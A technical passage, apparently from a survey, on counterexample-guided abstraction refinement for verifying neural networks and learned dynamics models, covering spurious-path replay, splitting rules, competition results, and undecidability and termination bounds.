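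A tool can also tighten bounds by assuming that the property is violated and using that assumption to narrow the range of possible values. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network with outputs y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2.5), for inputs between −1 and 1. The property to prove is y₂ > y₁, but linear bounds only give y₂ − y₁ ≥ −0.5. Assuming y₂ ≤ y₁ and applying linear programming narrows the range of x₁ − x₂ from [−2, 2] to [−1/3, 1]. New bounds computed from this range give y₂ − y₁ ≥ 0.25, which contradicts the assumption, so the property holds.

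In replay, the corresponding assumption is that the next state lies in the next cell. In the worked example, a run can move from B to C only from a state of at least 1.875. Runs from A reach only smaller states in B, so they cannot continue to C.

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) points out that a failed bound also supplies a candidate counterexample. Bound propagation yields a linear function w·x + b that lies below the network's safety margin everywhere in a box of inputs. The function's minimum is at a corner of the box, which the tool finds by taking the lower end of each input's range where the weight is positive and the upper end where it is negative. The tool then runs the network from that corner. If the property fails there, the violation is real. If it holds, the tool has ruled out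 only that point, but can use it to identify which neurons have loose bounds.

Li, Song and Li give an example with two equally weighted neurons, one with inputs from −2 to 18 and the other from −4 to 4. At the candidate point, where the inputs are 8 and 0, the linear upper bound exceeds the first neuron's true output by 1 and the second's by 2. They therefore split the second neuron into its on and off cases, whereas a rule based on width would split the first. Splitting a neuron this way, like splitting the start set, adds no cells.

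Refining the abstraction cannot make a later safety proof wrong, even if it is unknown whether the path is real or a faulty replay has classified a real path as spurious, because a finer partition still gives an over-approximation. However, refinement adds cells, and if the path is real, the refinement loop may never end.

### Rounding

Solvers often use real arithmetic, while the network's code rounds every result. So a start state that leads to a violation in real arithmetic may narrowly miss the violation when the code runs, especially on a long path. In the worked example, each step doubles any error while the state is above 1.75. An error of 10⁻⁷, about the spacing of single-precision numbers in that range, grows to about 0.1 in 20 steps.

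The 2026 competition rules include a convention for such cases. Ladner and colleagues ran each submitted counterexample in one fixed version of the network software. The input had to satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output also satisfied its constraints exactly, the counterexample counted as proof of a violation. If the output missed by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still received its points, but the result did not invalidate another tool's proof. Earlier editions had allowed a tolerance on the constraints, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct.

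A replay can follow the same convention by running the solver's start state in the code that engineers will use and treating near misses as undecided. Cell boundaries also need care because linear and mixed-integer solvers do not handle strict inequalities. They treat the cell [1, 1.5) as [1, 1.5], so they can return a solution at exactly 1.5, which belongs to the neighbouring cell.

Rounding errors can also invalidate refutations, unless the tool rounds every bound outward. PyRAT, another competition entrant, does this on ordinary processors. Wrong answers remain a practical concern. The organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN.

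### Paths with chosen actions

Without a controller, the set recursion becomes Rₖ₊₁ = f(Rₖ, U) ∩ cₖ₊₁, where U is the set of permitted actions, or a single action if the path specifies one for that step. The path is real if at least one sequence of actions makes the network follow it. A solver query therefore needs a separate action variable for each step, and a search has to vary the whole sequence. Three options at each of ten steps give 59,049 sequences.

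An aircraft collision-avoidance problem in Sasaki and colleagues' comparison shows the risk of fixing the actions in advance. Every second the system issues an advisory, and the pilot can respond with up to three different accelerations. The safety property must hold for every sequence of choices over ten seconds, but the tools checked only fixed strategies. With an initial climb rate of −22.5, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the aircraft safe if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer together. Even a proof for this "worst" strategy wouldn't cover every sequence, because a choice that looks less dangerous now can lead to a worse advisory later.

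If the system has a controller π, replay must instead compute each action as π(x), with the same timing as in the model. The tool immrax modeled a pendulum's controller as acting continuously rather than every 0.05 seconds, and it found a violation where the other three tools had proved the system safe.

### Paths that end in a loop

A counterexample to a liveness property can end in a loop that the run must repeat forever. For finite systems, Clarke and colleagues show that it is enough to replay the loop at most as many times as there are states in its smallest cell. This gives no finite bound for a network over real numbers, whose cells contain infinitely many states.

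Replaying such a loop may never give an answer. Suppose the worked example starts strictly between 1.75 and 2, and the counterexample stays in [1.5, 2) forever. The network maps (1.75, 2) to (1.75, 2.25), so every Rₖ is (1.75, 2) and none is empty. But each run doubles its distance from 1.75 at every step, so it eventually leaves the cell. The loop is therefore spurious, but proving this requires an argument about progress, such as the doubling distance.

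To confirm a loop, a tool can look for a set of states that the network maps into itself. Bound propagation can prove that a set has this property, because if the enclosure of the image fits inside the set, so does the image. In the worked example, [1, 1.5] maps into [1.25, 1.5], so the path that goes from A to B and stays there forever is real.

Tian and Duan (2011), in *Detecting Spurious Counterexamples Efficiently in Abstract Model Checking*, propose a test that avoids repeating the loop. For each cell, they compute the states that can be reached from the previous cell and those that can lead to the next, allowing extra steps within the cell. If the two sets do not overlap, the path is spurious. Because each cell is checked separately, the checks can run in parallel. However, Tian and Duan also treat a path as real if the sets overlap in every cell, which can be wrong. On the path A→B→B→C→D,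 the sets overlap in every cell before D, although no run from A leaves B. The overlap in the second B consists of states above 1.75, and no run from A reaches the states in B that lead to them.

### Models with a hidden state

A recurrent model has a hidden state h, a memory vector that it updates with each prediction: (x′, h′) = f(x, h, u). Replay has to track the pair (x, h), even if the cells depend only on x. For example, a model with x′ = x + h and h′ = h might start at x = 0 with h equal to either 1 or −1. The path 0→1→0 looks possible if each step is checked separately, because h = 1 allows the first step and h = −1 allows the second. But no run follows this path, since h never changes. A replay that picked a new h at each step would wrongly confirm it.

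The initial hidden state must also be defined, for example as a fixed vector or as the result of feeding in recent measurements. A fixed vector adds no initial uncertainty, but a large set of possible vectors may have too many dimensions to split. Many recurrent networks multiply smooth functions, which rules out the exact query with switches. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT support recurrent networks, but none of the networks that Ladner and colleagues describe for the competition's main track is recurrent, so that track's results give little indication of how replay scales for recurrent networks.

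### What current solvers can handle

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 competition had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. In 2026, it grew to 13 tools and 30 sets. In the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 violations. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

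Checking networks with a few hundred neurons is now routine if they have few inputs. One set of 186 problems uses aircraft-advisory networks with 300 neurons and five inputs. When researchers first tried these problems, some took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all of them with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Nine steps of a dynamics model with two layers of 16 neurons would have almost as many neurons, 288, but 18 layers instead of 6, so the bounds could become looser.

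The competition's closest match to a learned dynamics model is LSNC-ReLU, a set of 80 problems. A small ReLU network approximates the motion of a quadrotor, and the tools must check whether the quadrotor is stable under a neural controller. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 violations, under a time limit that averaged less than half a minute per problem. NNV and PyRAT, both established tools, found 9 and 8 violations but no proofs. In these problems, the tools check a stability condition rather than replay a path through many steps.

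Sasaki and colleagues' comparison covers many steps, but it models the dynamics with equations and uses networks only as controllers, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The tools must follow every run from the start set, whereas replay can discard runs that leave the path. CORA decided 21 of its 23 problems, although it proved one only for a smaller start set. The tools found violations in 7 seconds or less, but the longest proof took 58 minutes. The verdicts were essentially the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach became considerably faster.

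The number of steps can matter more than the size of the network. In one problem, a controller balances a pole on a cart for ten seconds, acting every 0.02 seconds, for a total of 500 steps. Only CORA obtained a proof, after shrinking the start set to 40% of its width in each dimension.

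## Which abstract state should be split, and where?

Replay identifies the failure cell, which is the one to repair. This is the last cell cₖ that runs of the network can reach by following the spurious path, and Clarke and colleagues call it the failure state. As on the small network, its dead-end states are the ones replay reaches, the set Rₖ, and its bad states are the ones with a successor in cₖ₊₁. If replay reaches the path's last cell but only safe states within it, the bad states are that cell's unsafe states.

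No state is both dead-end and bad, because such a state would have a successor in Rₖ₊₁, which is empty. Any cut that separates the dead-end states from the bad states removes this counterexample.

A similar path remains after the split if cₖ₋₁ also contains states that no run reaches and that lead to the bad states. This path goes through cₖ₋₁, the bad part of cₖ, and cₖ₊₁. Its replay fails one step earlier, at cₖ₋₁, so the next split happens there. If no cell occurs twice on the path, at most k + 1 splits remove every path through the original sequence of cells.

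### Why the smallest refinement is hard to find

There are usually many ways to separate the two sets. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the one that adds the fewest cells is NP-hard if the abstraction has product form, meaning that the tool sorts the values of each variable into classes and every combination of classes is a cell. In their example, the failure cell combines the values 3, 4 and 5 of one variable with the values 7, 8 and 9 of another. One valid refinement groups 3 with 4 and keeps all other values separate, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 cells. Another groups 4 with 5 and 7 with 9, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 cells, and no valid refinement has fewer.

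The difficulty comes from the irrelevant states, which are neither dead-end nor bad. Suppose the second variable is fixed, and a value of 3 for the first gives a dead-end state, 4 an irrelevant state and 5 a bad state. Then 4 can join either 3 or 5, but 3 and 5 must stay apart. With many values, the tool has to sort them into as few groups as possible, with every two members of a group compatible. Clarke and colleagues show that this is as hard as dividing a graph's nodes into the fewest groups whose members are all connected to each other, a standard NP-hard problem. They also consider it highly unlikely that a fast algorithm could reliably come close to the smallest number.

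Without irrelevant states, two values must be in different classes unless they have the same pattern of dead-end states. The smallest refinement is then unique, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds it. The implementation of Clarke and colleagues therefore treats irrelevant states as bad.

The theorem is less of an obstacle for networks because its proof allows a class to combine values that are not neighbours, such as 7 and 9, whereas a grid over real numbers divides each variable into intervals. The number of new cells is also a poor measure of how good a split is. On the small network, each of the three options tried for the first cut added one cell, but two led to a proof and the third led to endless splitting.

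In *Making Abstraction Refinement Efficient in Model Checking*, Tian and Duan (2010) avoid the NP-hard problem by giving up the product form. They add a new variable that is 0 on the dead-end states, 1 on the bad states and undefined everywhere else. This splits the failure cell into at most three cells and leaves all others unchanged. On a finite system, the work is proportional to the number of states.

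For a network, the tool would need a formula for each set. The formula for the bad states, "f(x) lies in cₖ₊₁", contains the whole network, so every later query about the new cells would include an extra copy of the network. A simple cut between the two sets avoids the extra copies.

### The shape and reach of a cut

The simplest cuts have the form x₁ < c. They produce boxes, which bound propagation can use directly, but many boxes are needed when the boundary between the dead-end and bad states is slanted. Suppose the failure cell is the unit square, the dead-end states satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, and the bad states satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.1. The oblique cut x₁ + x₂ < 1.05 separates them in one step. A staircase of boxes would need at least 11 boxes just to cover the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, because any box that covers more than 0.1 of the range of x₁ on that line also contains a bad state. Halving the gap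 between the sets roughly doubles this number.

Oblique cells need more computation. The tool must either solve an optimisation problem over a polytope or enclose the polytope in a box, which loses some precision. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses template polyhedra as a compromise; their sides can face only in directions chosen in advance. The method splits each of these cells, then uses mixed-integer programming to bound the probabilities with which a neural controller selects its actions.

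A cut can also apply to a single cell or to the whole state space. In a grid with ten intervals for each of three variables, dividing one interval everywhere adds 100 cells, while dividing one cell adds one. A new predicate divides every cell that has states on both sides of it. Cutting the whole space may remove several counterexamples at once, but the tool has to compute transitions for all the new cells.

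In Vinzent and colleagues' earlier experiments with hand-written predicates, the running time was lowest for a medium number of predicates. When there were few, each cell covered a large region and solver queries about the network were slow, but the number of cells grew exponentially as predicates were added.

### Splitting a cell or tightening a bound

If a tool computes transitions from enclosures, the failure cell may contain no bad states. The tool can check this by using a solver to search for a state x in cₖ with f(x) in cₖ₊₁. This one-step query needs only one copy of the network, however long the path is. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) calls one-step checks the most mature class of verification tools for neural controllers.

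If the solver finds no state in the cell whose successor lies in the next cell, the tool can delete the transition between them without adding a cell. The deletion remains valid when later splits divide either cell, because the smaller cells contain no new states. If the solver does find such a state, called a witness, the tool should split the cell. Vinzent and colleagues save both kinds of result from round to round. They can reuse a witness as long as it and its successor still lie in the two cells being checked.

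Manevich, Field and colleagues point out in *Abstract Counterexample-based Refinement for Powerset Domains* that software verifiers can also often choose where along the path to refine. On the small network, always splitting the cell with the loosest enclosure can mean splitting the wrong cell. The table shows the interval enclosures for the first three cells of the path A→B→C→D.

| Cell | Width of exact image | Width of interval enclosure | Excess |
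|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Cell C has the largest excess, but cell B needs splitting. Looseness is a worse guide to which cell to split than to which bound to tighten, as in the neuron-splitting rule of Li, Song and Li.

### Refinement when a network selects the actions

Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann developed a complete refinement loop for systems with a neural controller. In these systems, each state variable is an integer within fixed limits. Each action has one or more rules, and each rule has a condition for when it applies and linear formulas for the new values. The network selects an action, and if several of that action's rules apply, any of them may determine the next state.

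An earlier version of the method depended on hand-written predicates. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) criticises this, along with the need for full access to the network and a formal model of the task. The 2023 method finds the predicates automatically but still has the other two requirements.

An abstract path can be false because the rules do not permit it, as in ordinary software, or because the network selects a different action. Suppose the path requires the action "left" at some point, but replay arrives there in a state s where the network selects "right". The abstract model contains the transition because the network selects "left" in another state of the same cell, called the witness w.

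Ideally, the new predicates would describe the boundary between the states where the network selects "left" and those where it does not. Vinzent and colleagues leave an exact description to future work and offer two approximations:

- *Concretization exclusion* separates s from every other state. For each variable v, it adds the predicates v ≤ s(v) − 1 and v ≥ s(v) + 1.
- *Witness splitting* separates s from w. For each variable in which they differ, it adds v < w(v) if s has the smaller value and v > w(v) if s has the larger one.

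For example, suppose s has position 3 and load 7, and w has position 5 and load 4. Concretization exclusion adds four predicates: position ≤ 2, position ≥ 4, load ≤ 6 and load ≥ 8. Witness splitting adds two: position < 5 and load > 4.

The abstraction must also track which earlier states lead to s, and the method uses weakest preconditions for this. The weakest precondition of a predicate is the condition that must hold before a step for the predicate to hold after it. The tool finds it by substitution. If a rule increases the position by 2, then "position < 5" holds after the step exactly when "position < 3" holds before it. One step earlier, the condition is "position < 1". The tool adds all three predicates, so it refines the earlier cells on the path in the same round.

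Each round has three steps:

1. Ignoring the network, a solver checks whether the rules permit the path's sequence of steps from the start cell. If they do not, the tool adds the condition that failed and its weakest preconditions.
2. If the rules do permit the sequence, the solver returns one concrete path. The tool runs the network on each state of this path. If the network selects the required action every time, the tool reports a real violation.
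3. Otherwise, the tool refines at the first state where the network selects a different action.

Step 2 tests only one candidate, so it can miss a real violation. Vinzent and colleagues prove that the loop still finishes with the right answer, even without an exact query over the whole path. Each refinement separates at least two states that previously shared a cell, and with finitely many states this can happen only finitely often.

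An unlucky choice of candidate adds rounds but cannot cause a wrong verdict, since every refined abstraction is still an over-approximation. In one test problem, the network's decisions caused the refinements in 20 of the 22 rounds. Vinzent and colleagues presume that the tool needed these refinements to find the right start state.

### What the experiments found

The 27 test problems used networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each, and each problem had a 12-hour limit. In Blocksworld, a state is unsafe if too many blocks are on the table. In the sliding-tile puzzle, certain tile positions are unsafe, and in Transport, a truck must deliver packages across a bridge with limited capacity. Moves in the first two domains can fail, and a safety proof covers every pattern of failures. The table gives the results for witness splitting.

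| Domain | Problems | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | Time when decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 18 | 12 | 1 | 5 | 9 s to 8.1 h |
| Sliding tiles | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4.7 min to 11.7 h |
| Transport | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 s to 64 s |
| Total | 27 | 14 | 6 | 7 | 1 s to 11.7 h |

The tool decided all nine problems with the smallest networks but only five of the nine with the largest, which have just 128 hidden neurons.

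None of the six nuXmv methods tested proved a network safe, although five can do so in principle. nuXmv did find all six violations, and on three of them its best method was 10 to 22 times as fast as witness splitting. On the three Transport problems, witness splitting was 11 to 190 times as fast as nuXmv's best method.

Concretization exclusion isolates one state at a time, which is practical only when there are few such states. It was faster than witness splitting on 11 problems, mostly easy ones, but decided three fewer problems overall.

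Search order mattered more than the choice between these two rules. Each round needs only one path to an unsafe cell, so the tool first explores the cells that disagree with the unsafe condition on the fewest predicates. Without this heuristic, witness splitting decided 13 problems instead of 20. On one Blocksworld problem with a real violation, the heuristic cut the time from eight hours to under three minutes. It can't shorten the last round of a safety proof, where the tool must explore every reachable cell. Reusing transitions from earlier rounds usually saved only a little time.

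### What carries over to a learned dynamics model

A learned dynamics model replaces the rules with a network. Step 1 of the method then cannot be used, because there is no simple description of the dynamics to check before involving the network.

Weakest preconditions also become computationally demanding. The weakest precondition of "x < 1.6" is "f(x) < 1.6", which contains a copy of the network, and going back ten steps takes ten copies. A tool could substitute a linear bound for f. On the cell [1, 1.6875) of the small network, CROWN's upper bound, 29/22 + (2/11)x, guarantees f(x) < 1.6 for every x below 1.55, while the exact limit is 1.675. The tool can still use "x < 1.55" as a predicate, but this predicate does not describe exactly which states satisfy "x < 1.6" after the step, and the proof that each round makes progress relies on that exactness.

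Witness splitting is easy to transfer to learned models. The tool runs the network from a start state until the run leaves the abstract path, uses the solver to find a witness in the last cell the run shared with the path, and splits that cell between the run's state and the witness. It doesn't need to compute the full sets of dead-end and bad states, which is an advantage for large networks.

The drawback is that separating two states may not separate the two sets. On the path A→B→C→D, the run from 0 leaves the path after x = 1. If the solver returns the witness 1.9, a cut halfway between 1 and 1.9 falls at 1.45. Runs also reach states from 1.45 up to 1.5, which the cut leaves in the same cell as the bad states, so a path through A, the upper part of B, C and D remains. The next round might use the run from 0.95, which reaches 1.475. If the witness is again 1.9, the midpoint is 1.6875, and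 cutting there completes the proof.

Cutting at the witness, as Vinzent and colleagues do, is riskier with real-valued variables. A cut at 1.9 leaves the states between 1.875 and 1.9 in the lower cell, and these also lead to C. The solver could return 1.89 as the next witness, then 1.885, and so on, and refinement might never remove the path. Integer variables rule this out because only finitely many values lie between two states.

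### Cuts near the decision boundary

In a workshop paper from later in 2023, *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues tried to place cuts closer to the network's decision boundary. Witness splitting adds a predicate for every variable in which s and w differ, including any that have no effect on the network's decision.

The new method starts at w and moves some of the variables part of the way towards s. A set of variables is irrelevant if no such move changes the selected action while the other variables stay fixed. The tool uses a solver to build an irrelevant set one variable at a time, then adds predicates only for the remaining variables. A binary search finds the smallest move at which at least one variable matters, which also estimates where the boundary lies.

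The tool tests the least sensitive variables first. To measure sensitivity, it changes one variable from its lowest to its highest value and adds up the resulting changes in the network's outputs. The same measure would work for a learned dynamics model, whose outputs are the next state.

The experiments covered 18 of the earlier problems, with ten random seeds each. The method reduced the number of predicates that came from the network's decisions. On one six-block problem, the average fell from 30 to 17, but the number of rounds rose from 20 to 31 and the total number of predicates fell only from 48 to 45.

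Variants of the new method were fastest on seven problems, rules that cut every differing variable on five, cutting only the most sensitive variable on three, and a random choice of variables and cut points on one. On nine problems, the random choice took time of the same order of magnitude as the fastest rule. Vinzent, Wu and colleagues call the results "highly inconclusive" and suspect that the test problems are too small to show a difference.

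The repeated runs also make the earlier times look less reliable. In the first experiments, witness splitting proved one six-block network safe in 22 minutes. It averaged about nine hours on the same problem over ten seeds, with each timeout counted as 24 hours. But at least one repeated run proved the safety of a network that the first experiments had left undecided. Much of this variation probably comes from which witness the solver returns, so comparisons of splitting rules based on single runs are unreliable.

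*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) keeps witness splitting and applies it to systems with random outcomes. It also adds predicates that separate start states when different paths to the unsafe states need different start states.

### Splitting hidden states with a support vector machine

The hidden state of a recurrent network may have hundreds of entries, far too many for a grid. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) splits it differently. The networks in the paper read a sequence of symbols and accept or reject it. The goal is to find a small finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states, that gives the same answers.

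The method maintains two descriptions of the network. One is an automaton proposed by L*, a learning algorithm that queries the network on chosen sequences. The other is an abstraction that groups the hidden states into cells, starting with a single cell. The method explores both together, looking for two sequences that lead to the same cell but to different states of the automaton.

When the tool finds such a pair, at least one description is wrong. Because the automaton's two states differ, it accepts some continuation after one sequence and rejects it after the other. The tool runs the network on both extended sequences. If the automaton misclassified either one, L* revises it. If it classified both correctly, the two hidden states behave differently, so the tool splits the cell that contains them.

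The tool makes the split by training a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. With one variable and a straight boundary, it would cut at the midpoint between the nearest examples on either side. Weiss and colleagues use curved boundaries to separate the newly reached hidden state from those that had already reached the cell.

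Each split adds one abstract state, regardless of the number of dimensions, whereas cutting each of 50 dimensions in half would create 2⁵⁰ cells. The first refinement is an exception because it cuts along the ten dimensions in which the hidden states differ most, to keep the loop from stopping too early with a trivial automaton.

The method found the correct automaton for each of seven standard test languages in less than two seconds. It also extracted small, accurate automata within 30 seconds from networks trained on more complex random languages. On those networks, a fixed grid with two intervals per dimension did not finish within 1,000 seconds, and its incomplete automata often had more than 60,000 states.

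The method can expose errors that ordinary testing misses. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no mistakes on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples. The method soon found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, whereas random sampling found no errors in 400 seconds.

The tool splits a cell only when the network reaches two hidden states in it that lead to different answers, so loose bounds never cause unnecessary splits. But the abstraction is not an over-approximation, because the tool takes each cell's transitions from the first hidden state that reaches it.

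Suppose the tool explored the small network in this way and reached B first at 1.2 and later at 1.9. The successor of 1.2 is 1.4, so the abstraction would contain only the transition from B to itself. It would miss the run from 1.9 to the unsafe value 4.15 unless the comparison with the automaton separated 1.2 from 1.9. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that an automaton can agree with the abstraction without matching the network. In one of their experiments, the loop stopped at a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

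The method is therefore suited to falsification. To prove safety, a tool could keep the support-vector cells and enclose their images by bound propagation, but it would first have to enclose each curved cell in a simpler shape. Straight boundaries would be easier to handle because a solver can use them directly as linear constraints. Weiss and colleagues expect that other classifiers might work similarly well but did not test any.

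## Does the loop terminate on continuous neural dynamics?

On a finite system with N states, the loop makes at most N − 1 splits if each split separates at least two states that shared a cell. A network on a computer also has finitely many states, because a 32-bit number has at most 2³² values. But a state made up of just two such numbers can take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values, so the guarantee has no practical value.

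Over the real numbers there is no such limit, and the worked example showed that badly placed cuts can keep the loop running forever on a safe network. For some networks, no choice of cuts would make the loop terminate.

### Why no algorithm settles every case

A reachability problem is to decide whether any run from the start set ever enters a given target set. A network is safe if no such run enters the unsafe states. For networks that feed their output back as input, this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer on every instance in finite time. The proofs rely on constructing networks that imitate computer programs, and on the fact that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will halt.

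Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, used neurons that leave values between 0 and 1 unchanged, raise anything lower to 0 and reduce anything higher to 1. Call this function σ. The difficulty is to store a program's unlimited memory in a fixed number of neurons. Their solution writes a stack of bits as the digits of one number q in base 4, with digit 1 for a 0 bit and digit 3 for a 1 bit. A stack with 1 on top and 0 beneath it becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. The network can then work on the stack with simple arithmetic:

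- σ(4q − 2) reads the top bit, and here it gives σ(1.25) = 1.
- 4q − 3 removes a top bit of 1, which leaves 0.25, the code for a stack containing only 0.
- q/4 + 3/4 adds a 1 on top, which turns 0.25 back into 0.8125.

Two such stacks can serve as the memory of any program, and a single network of 1,058 neurons can run every program. No algorithm can therefore always determine whether a given neuron will ever output 0. The question is decidable if neurons output only 0 or 1, because the network then has finitely many states. It is undecidable for ReLU networks too, because σ(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), so two ReLU neurons can replace each of the original ones.

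Reachability can be undecidable even when the state has few dimensions. *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems* (Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon, 1994) showed that repeatedly applying a piecewise-linear map in two dimensions can carry out any computation. *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (Ghahremani, Kelmendi and Ouaknine, 2023) described the one-dimensional problem as still open even for maps with two pieces, and solved it for those that never send two states to the same successor. Its definition allows a map to be discontinuous where its pieces meet, which a ReLU network cannot be.

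*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) contains the result closest to a learned dynamics model. It considers a network that controls another system, but in the proof that system just returns the network's output as the next state, so the network supplies all the dynamics. The state holds the current line number of a program and the values of two counters. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero.

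The network has to carry out only the instruction on the current line p. It can recognise line ℓ with three ReLU neurons, for example, because

ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − ℓ) + ReLU(p − ℓ − 1)

equals 1 when p = ℓ and 0 at every other whole number. Six hidden layers with whole-number weights are enough for the entire construction, and the problem is undecidable even from a single start state.

Violations are easier to find than safety proofs. For a ReLU network, a tool can compute the exact reachable set after each step, and if the network is unsafe, this search eventually finds a violation. Schilling and Zimmermann therefore call the problem semi-decidable. A tool can run the search alongside refinement so that spurious counterexamples never prevent it from finding a real one.

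No search can confirm safety for every safe network. In particular, some safe ReLU networks with rational weights have no finite partition into flat-sided cells with rational boundaries that proves them safe, however well the tool chooses its cuts. If they all had one, a tool could list all such partitions and check each. Together with the search for violations, this would decide every case, which is impossible. The theorem does not establish which networks lack such a proof, and a network trained to predict a pendulum need not be one of them.

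### When an exact finite abstraction exists

Termination is easiest to guarantee if the network has a finite bisimulation. For a network with one successor per state, this is a partition of the states into finitely many cells, where all states in a cell move to the same next cell and no cell contains both safe and unsafe states. Every abstract path from an initial cell then corresponds to a real run.

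The loop can find such a proof without knowing the bisimulation in advance. Suppose its initial cells do not cut through any bisimulation cell. All states in one bisimulation cell have successors in the same bisimulation cells, so separating exactly the bad states of a failure cell from its other states never divides a bisimulation cell. The number of bisimulation cells therefore limits the number of splits.

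Few networks meet this condition. In a bisimulation, if a cell leads to the unsafe set, all its states reach that set in the same number of steps. On the small network, states just above 1.75 can take arbitrarily many steps to reach 3, so a bisimulation would need infinitely many cells. This is why cutting around the bad states never finished there. A safety proof needs much less, because its cells don't have to describe the behaviour of states with x > 1.6875 accurately.

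### A bounded horizon and a safety margin

Many requirements cover a limited time, such as the next 20 steps. For these, sufficiently small cells always give a proof if all real runs keep a positive distance from the unsafe states. The required cell size depends on the network's Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. Here, distance means the largest difference in any one variable.

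Suppose every cell has diameter at most ε, and the tool computes the cells' images exactly. Take an abstract path c₀, c₁, …, c_T that starts in an initial cell. Choose a start state x₀ in c₀ and follow its real run x₀, x₁, …, x_T. Let dₖ be the largest distance from xₖ to any state in cₖ.

1. At the start, d₀ ≤ ε, because x₀ lies in c₀.
2. The transition from cₖ to cₖ₊₁ has a witness y in cₖ whose successor f(y) lies in cₖ₊₁. The distance from xₖ to y is at most dₖ, so the distance from xₖ₊₁ to f(y) is at most L·dₖ.
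3. Every other state in cₖ₊₁ is within ε of f(y), so dₖ₊₁ ≤ L·dₖ + ε.

Applying the last inequality T times gives

d_T ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^T).

If the right-hand side is smaller than the safety margin, c_T cannot contain an unsafe state. The same holds at every earlier step because the sum has fewer terms. The table shows the resulting cell sizes for a margin of 0.1 when the states fill a unit square or a four-dimensional unit cube.

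| L | Steps | Largest allowed ε | Cells in 2 dimensions | Cells in 4 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 40 | 0.000011 | 7.8 × 10⁹ | 6.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1.2 | 20 | 0.00044 | 5.1 million | 2.6 × 10¹³ |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0048 | 44,000 | 1.9 × 10⁹ |
| 0.9 | any number | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10⁸ |

Loose enclosures increase these numbers. If an enclosure extends past the exact image by up to κε, each step adds (1 + κ)ε instead of ε. With κ = 1, the cells must be about half as wide, so two dimensions require about four times as many cells and four dimensions about sixteen times as many.

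The bound also guarantees that the loop terminates on a bounded region if the tool always splits the widest cell on the abstract path in half along its longest side. Any abstract path to an unsafe cell within T steps must pass through a cell wider than the allowed ε, and the tool runs out of such cells after finitely many splits. A finite horizon can help other rules terminate too. On the small network, each cut in the otherwise endless sequence makes the shortest path to the unsafe cell one step longer, so for a property that covers 20 steps the cuts would end after 18 splits.

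The guarantee often greatly overestimates the number of cells needed. The small network has L = 2 because of its steepest piece, and its runs stay 1.5 away from the unsafe states. For 20 steps, the formula requires more than four million equal cells between 0 and 3, but the loop proved safety for all time with five cells in total. The formula requires so many because it applies the steepest slope at every step, even though the runs never enter that piece after leaving the start set.

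### Contracting dynamics

If L is less than 1, every step brings any two states closer together, and the network is contracting. The sum 1 + L + L² + … then never exceeds 1/(1 − L), so one cell size works for every horizon. This is why the last row of the table needs no limit on the number of steps.

For a ReLU network, a tool can check contraction by bounding the slope on each linear piece. But many useful models are not contractions. If a robot stays where it is when nobody steers it, two robots that start a metre apart remain a metre apart, so an accurate model has a Lipschitz constant L of at least 1.

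Stability is a weaker requirement than contraction. Runs must stay near an equilibrium and eventually approach it, but they may move apart on the way. Unlike contraction, stability can't always be checked. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) reviews earlier proofs that stability is undecidable for continuous piecewise-linear systems in three dimensions. It is also undecidable for linear systems with a ReLU network as the controller.

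### Safety that survives small disturbances

The loop can terminate over an unlimited horizon without contraction if the network would remain safe under a small disturbance at every step. Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, call a system robust if arbitrarily small disturbances do not change which states it can reach. They proved that reachability is decidable for robust piecewise-linear maps by refining a grid until it gives an answer.

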